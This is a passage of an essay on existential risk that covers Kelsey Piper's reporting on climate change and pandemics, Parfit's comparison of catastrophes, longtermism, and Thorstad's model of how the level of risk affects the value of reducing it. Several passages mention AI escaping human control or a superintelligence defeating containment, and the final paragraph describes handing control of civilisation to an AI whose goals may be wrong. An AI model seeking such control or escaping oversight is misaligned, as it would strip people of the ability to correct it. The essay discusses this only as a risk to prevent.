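Among these risks, Piper's clearest judgement is about climate change. In June 2019 the news site *Vice* ran a story about a "high likelihood" that civilisation would end within 30 years, based on a report from an Australian think tank. In *Will climate change kill everyone — or just lots and lots of people?*, Piper (2019) checked the claim and found that it didn't hold up. The report warned that more than half the world's population would face over 20 days a year of heat beyond what humans can survive. One of the climate scientists she quotes traced this warning to a paper that counted a heatwave as deadly if it was likely to kill at least one person.

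She also interviewed David Spratt, who co-wrote the report. He agreed that much of the coverage was exaggerated, but defended looking at the worst case because sensible risk management means finding the worst possible outcome and preventing it. Piper partly agrees. She thinks the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, was too optimistic in insisting that the world could still keep warming below 2°C. But she reports that most models show a disaster that humanity would survive. Extreme poverty might return to its 1980 level and hundreds of millions of people might die, but there would still be a civilisation, as there was in 1980.

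"Climate change won’t kill us all. That matters," she concludes. One reason it matters is practical. If extinction were likely, it might be worth spraying particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, despite side effects that nobody fully understands. If it isn't, she would keep that option in reserve. A version of the article dated 28 June has a calmer headline, *Is climate change an “existential threat” — or just a catastrophic one?*

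In discussing the most extreme warming, Piper relied partly on John Halstead, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge. He told her that even 10°C of warming would not really cause industrial civilisation to collapse. She notes that his analysis had not yet been peer reviewed and that others dispute the point. Halstead later put the indirect existential risk from climate change at around one in 100,000, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, which is a hundredth of Ord's estimate for climate change. Piper gives no probability in her article and doesn't consider whether a damaged climate could make some other catastrophe more likely, which is the part that worries Ord more.

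Piper was quicker than many journalists to take the coronavirus seriously. According to EA Forum, she raised the possibility of a global pandemic and stressed the importance of an early response. When she wrote on 6 February 2020 that people shouldn't scold others for worrying about the virus, the United States had only about a dozen confirmed cases. Six days earlier, her employer, Vox, had answered "No" in the Twitter post *Is this going to be a deadly pandemic?* (2020). But she wasn't the first to raise the alarm. *Did LessWrong call Covid-19 early?* points out that the *New York Times* had reported on 2 February that experts increasingly expected a pandemic.

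In *How to make Covid the last pandemic*, Piper writes that she had been haunted since early 2020 by the question of what a much deadlier virus would do. The original SARS virus killed almost 10 percent of people with confirmed infections and MERS more than 30 percent, but neither spread easily. She notes that there is usually a trade-off between how contagious a virus is and how lethal it is, though smallpox was one exception. Fodor cites the same trade-off as a reason to doubt that an extinction-level pathogen is possible. Smallpox shows that a disease can be both very contagious and very deadly, but such a disease could still fall far short of killing everyone.

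Piper does not rank AI against pandemics in any of this work. In 2022 she wrote about both under similar headlines, one describing AI experts as "increasingly afraid" of what they were creating and the other titled *Why experts are terrified of a human-made pandemic*. In the pandemic article, she argued that protecting people gets harder as biology advances. Although "terrified" is the stronger word, both headlines describe experts' feelings and should not be read as a ranking of the two risks.

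Piper's coverage includes a more hopeful view of pandemics than of superintelligence. She reported on a plan by Kevin Esvelt, a professor at MIT, for preparing for the next pandemic. MIT News quotes Esvelt as saying that a prepared society "could weather even a worst-case scenario", meaning the deliberate release of a virus engineered to be extra deadly and extra contagious. In her 2025 review, Piper gave human plans to contain a superintelligence little chance of working. Together, these views suggest that AI is the harder danger to survive, but the optimism about pandemics is Esvelt's, and Piper gives no odds of either disaster happening.

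## Does the case depend on caring about the far future?

The case for preventing large disasters doesn't depend on caring about the far future. The claim that human extinction would be far worse than any disaster people could recover from mostly does. Derek Parfit argued for that claim in 1984, in *Reasons and Persons*, by comparing three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population
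- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of humanity. He thought the difference between that war and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" (quoted in The New York Review of Books), because killing the last 1 percent would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess in *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). Most of the people they asked thought extinction would be very bad and wanted governments to put resources into preventing it. But most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors, as Parfit had guessed. According to Futurism, people cared more about extinction when they were optimistic about the future, which makes sense because losing the future is only bad if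 it would have been good.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, extends Parfit's comparison into a general argument:

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, future people could vastly outnumber those alive today.
2. Their lives would mostly be good, and it is better if more good lives are lived.
3. People matter equally whenever they live.
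4. An existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those good lives.
5. People today can make such a catastrophe less likely.
6. So reducing existential risk is one of the most important things people can do.

Ord supports the first premise in the introduction to *The Precipice* by pointing out that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Wilkinson suggests in *How to neglect the long term* that humanity's descendants may outnumber the 8 billion people alive in 2023 by more than 100,000 to one, which would be over 800 trillion people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth over 800 million lives on average. Figures this large are why the argument impresses people and why some distrust it.

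### Ord's other reasons

Besides the longtermist reason for preventing an existential catastrophe, Ord gives four others, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first is that a catastrophe could make people alive today suffer and die. Another is that earlier generations made enormous sacrifices to build up knowledge and prosperity, and since nobody can repay them, people today might owe it to them to pass these on.

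Ord also treats humanity as a single agent with its own character. A prudent person protects their long-term interests, and a prudent civilisation would do the same. Finally, humans may be the only rational beings in the universe. If so, nobody else could understand and appreciate it in their place.

These reasons appeal to people who don't want to add up the happiness of trillions of strangers, but only the first applies to someone who doesn't care whether humanity continues. A debt to the past, for example, is a reason to prevent extinction only if people can repay it by having successors.

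Jim Holt's article in The New York Review of Books offers another reason, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler asks how people would feel if they learned that a supernova would destroy the world in a hundred years. He thinks they would be deeply depressed even if they expected to die before then, because projects such as looking for a cure for cancer would lose much of their point. This gives people a selfish reason to care about the next few generations, but little reason to care about the next billion years.

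### What the immediate effects are worth

Ord writes that there is "already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects", as EA Forum quotes him. His one in ten estimate for AI shows why. If every AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be:

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million

Lowering the risk from 10 to 9 percent would save 80 million lives on average if every existential catastrophe killed everyone. That figure is too high for Ord's estimate, which includes catastrophes that leave people alive. If half of them killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, the number would fall to 40 million. Fewer still would be people alive today, because a catastrophe in 2110 would mostly kill people who haven't been born yet. But even a small fraction of 40 million is a lot of lives.

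The result depends heavily on the probability. With Fodor's estimate of one in 2,000, the risk from AI amounts to 4 million expected deaths, and removing a tenth of it would prevent 400,000 of them. A longtermist who expects 800 trillion future people could accept Fodor's estimate and still rank AI among the top priorities. Someone who cares only about the present therefore has more reason than a longtermist to ask whether Ord's estimate is right.

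Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that the case for preventing catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism. They think governments can rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a policy costs with what it is worth to citizens. They object to democratic governments using the longtermist argument because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

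The longtermist argument gives a reason to put existential risks in a category of their own, but the immediate deaths give hardly any. In Parfit's example, a war that kills 99 percent of 8 billion people kills 7.92 billion, and one that kills everyone kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only those deaths would have a strong reason to prevent both wars, but would consider the second only about 1 percent worse.

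### Sparrow's worry about lesser disasters

Robert Sparrow argues in *Defending the far future*, a review for *Australian Book Review*, that the focus on existential risk may distract people from more pressing disasters. His main example is climate change. Ord thinks even 20°C of warming would probably not cause extinction, though he calls it an unparalleled tragedy. Sparrow finds little comfort in humanity's likely survival when 1°C has already caused so much damage. He adds that many people face starvation, disease or civil war and have no time to think about humanity's long-term survival.

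Ord denies that people should abandon their present concerns. He worked on global poverty first and writes that he came to the long-term future "only reluctantly". By his estimate, the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on preventing existential catastrophes, under a hundredth of what it spends on ice cream. He suggests raising this to match ice cream spending, which wouldn't take much money from climate policy or foreign aid. But attention is harder to find than money, and Ord himself calls it "scarce and precious", so Sparrow's worry is still partly justified.

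Sparrow also thinks Ord is too timid about AI. Ord recommends proceeding with caution, arguing that a few rogue developers could defeat any ban. Sparrow replies that they could defeat regulation too, whenever it got in the way of profit or national interest.

### Piper's two essays and her later view

The headline of Piper's 2019 Vox essay, "Human extinction would be a uniquely awful tragedy. Why don't we act like it?", states Parfit's view as fact in everyday language, though editors often write headlines. The subtitle is about how pessimism affects the way people think about extinction. This was also a theme of Schubert's research, which Schubert discussed with Vox, quite possibly for the same article.

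In her second essay, published on 26 September 2019, Piper considered whether this is the most important century in history. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had just started a debate about this with *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He pointed out that people can be longtermists without believing that they live at the most influential time. In a later version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, he concludes that we are quite unlikely to be living at such a time. If that is right, he thinks, altruists should generally invest their money for later instead of trying to do good immediately. Ord disagrees and argues in his book that this is the most important era of human history.

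According to History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?*, Piper wrote that the underlying goal of the debate was to work out what societies should prioritise to secure humanity's long-term future. That goal is a reason to take the question seriously, whichever answer is right.

Three years after those essays, Piper reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* in a November 2022 article of the same name. She agrees "99%" with the longtermist worldview, accepting that the future could contain trillions of lives and that people today can predictably affect it. Her doubts are about MacAskill's methods. He gives examples such as the abolition of slavery to show that campaigners can change a society's values for centuries. She asks how many other people tried to change the distant future and failed, and notes that even simple charity projects often go wrong.

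Piper thinks preventing extinction is more concrete, because people can make better protective equipment or test wastewater for new diseases. She also expects the danger soon. She writes that the world is unprepared and "likely to make an irrecoverable mistake and all die". Taken literally, "likely" implies a higher probability than Ord's one in six, although she gives no number or date. She sees her main duty to future people as making sure they get to exist at all.

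Elsewhere in the review, Piper says that people who work on cash transfers or clean water usually agree that future people matter but doubt that anyone can predictably help them. She also reports that MacAskill puts the chance of losing control to AI this century at around 3 percent, and that most longtermists are more pessimistic. Ord and MacAskill can agree about the value of the future even though their estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of about three.

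### Is it good to add more people?

The second premise of the longtermist argument is the most controversial among philosophers. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives would be miserable but not good to create people whose lives would be happy. A long future would surely contain some miserable lives, and on this view the happy ones couldn't make up for them. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might even prefer a peaceful extinction, for instance if everyone agreed to have no more children.

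Ord replies that nobody can be certain the asymmetry is true. If humanity survives, later generations can still choose to die out peacefully, but extinction would leave no chance to reconsider. The reviewer answers that survival also carries irreversible risks, since humanity might become trapped in a dystopia. Ord also suggests that humanity's descendants might relieve the suffering of aliens, but this depends on whether there are aliens who need their help.

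People who accept the asymmetry can still agree that a permanent dystopia would be terrible. The reviewer thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks. If that's right, the moral case for preventing an AI catastrophe has wider support than the case for deflecting an asteroid.

Another objection starts from the common belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it. People who deflected an asteroid would be partly responsible for every miserable life that followed, while people who did nothing would merely have allowed everyone to die. This seems a poor reason to let the asteroid hit. For AI, the same principle would count against building a dangerous system, because its builders would be causing the harm.

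The reviewer's point about tiny probabilities is more troubling. Suppose people could either save 100 lives for certain or take a one in a billion chance of saving humanity's future. If that future is valuable enough, the gamble has the higher expected value, but many people find it hard to accept that it is the better choice. Any one donation or research project might have only a tiny effect on the risk, even though Ord puts the risk itself at one in ten.

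### Thorstad's calculation

David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that more good lives are better. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that a high level of risk makes preventing extinction less valuable than longtermists think, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of all future centuries is then:

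*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is one in six, this comes to 5*v*, so the whole future is worth only five centuries. Now suppose people halve the risk for this century alone. Their chance of reaching the next century rises by one in twelve. Once there, they could expect six centuries' worth of value, counting that one, so the gain is one twelfth of 6*v*, or half a century. The gain is the same at any other level of risk:

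| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 1 in 100 | 99*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999*v* | 0.5*v* |

When the risk is low, humanity has a long future to protect, but halving the risk barely changes its chance of survival, so the two effects cancel out. Removing one percentage point of risk instead gains 0.5*v* when the risk is 2 percent but only 0.06*v* when it is one in six.

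Half a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, so Thorstad's argument doesn't weaken the case based on immediate effects. It does undermine the idea that even a minuscule reduction in risk is worth more than anything else. In this model, reducing the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

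Holt has the opposite worry, that removing all human-made risk would be so valuable that people would have to sacrifice almost anything to achieve it. He also starts with a one in six risk in every century, but imagines halving it permanently. By his count, which includes the present century, this raises the value of the future from 6 centuries to 12. Removing all human-made risk would raise it to 10,000. Ord has replied that there can be limits on how much people are morally required to sacrifice even if everyone matters equally, just as there are when people live in different countries. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could reduce risk for millions of years.

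Ord can avoid Thorstad's conclusion because he doesn't expect the risk to stay this high. Suppose the risk remains at one in six per century for three centuries and then falls to one in 10,000, roughly his estimate for natural risks. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 116 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at one in six forever.

But the danger would have to pass quickly. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should do a lot to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

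Thorstad isn't convinced by the reasons for expecting the period of danger to be short. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks he says too little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Greater unity between countries would help, since each country now has little reason to pay for everyone else's safety. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population. Even if one of them acted for all of humanity, it would protect at most 20 times as many people as it does now, which Thorstad considers far too small a change.

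The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments that the period of danger will be short, but notes that the risk in it comes from consumption, while the largest risks on Ord's list come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send them towards it.

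Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for example by giving a single entity enough control over civilisation to manage every other risk. If so, reducing the risk from AI this century could be worth far more than in his simple model. But people would have to hand over a great deal of control, and if the system's goals were wrong, the result would be the catastrophe Ord fears most.
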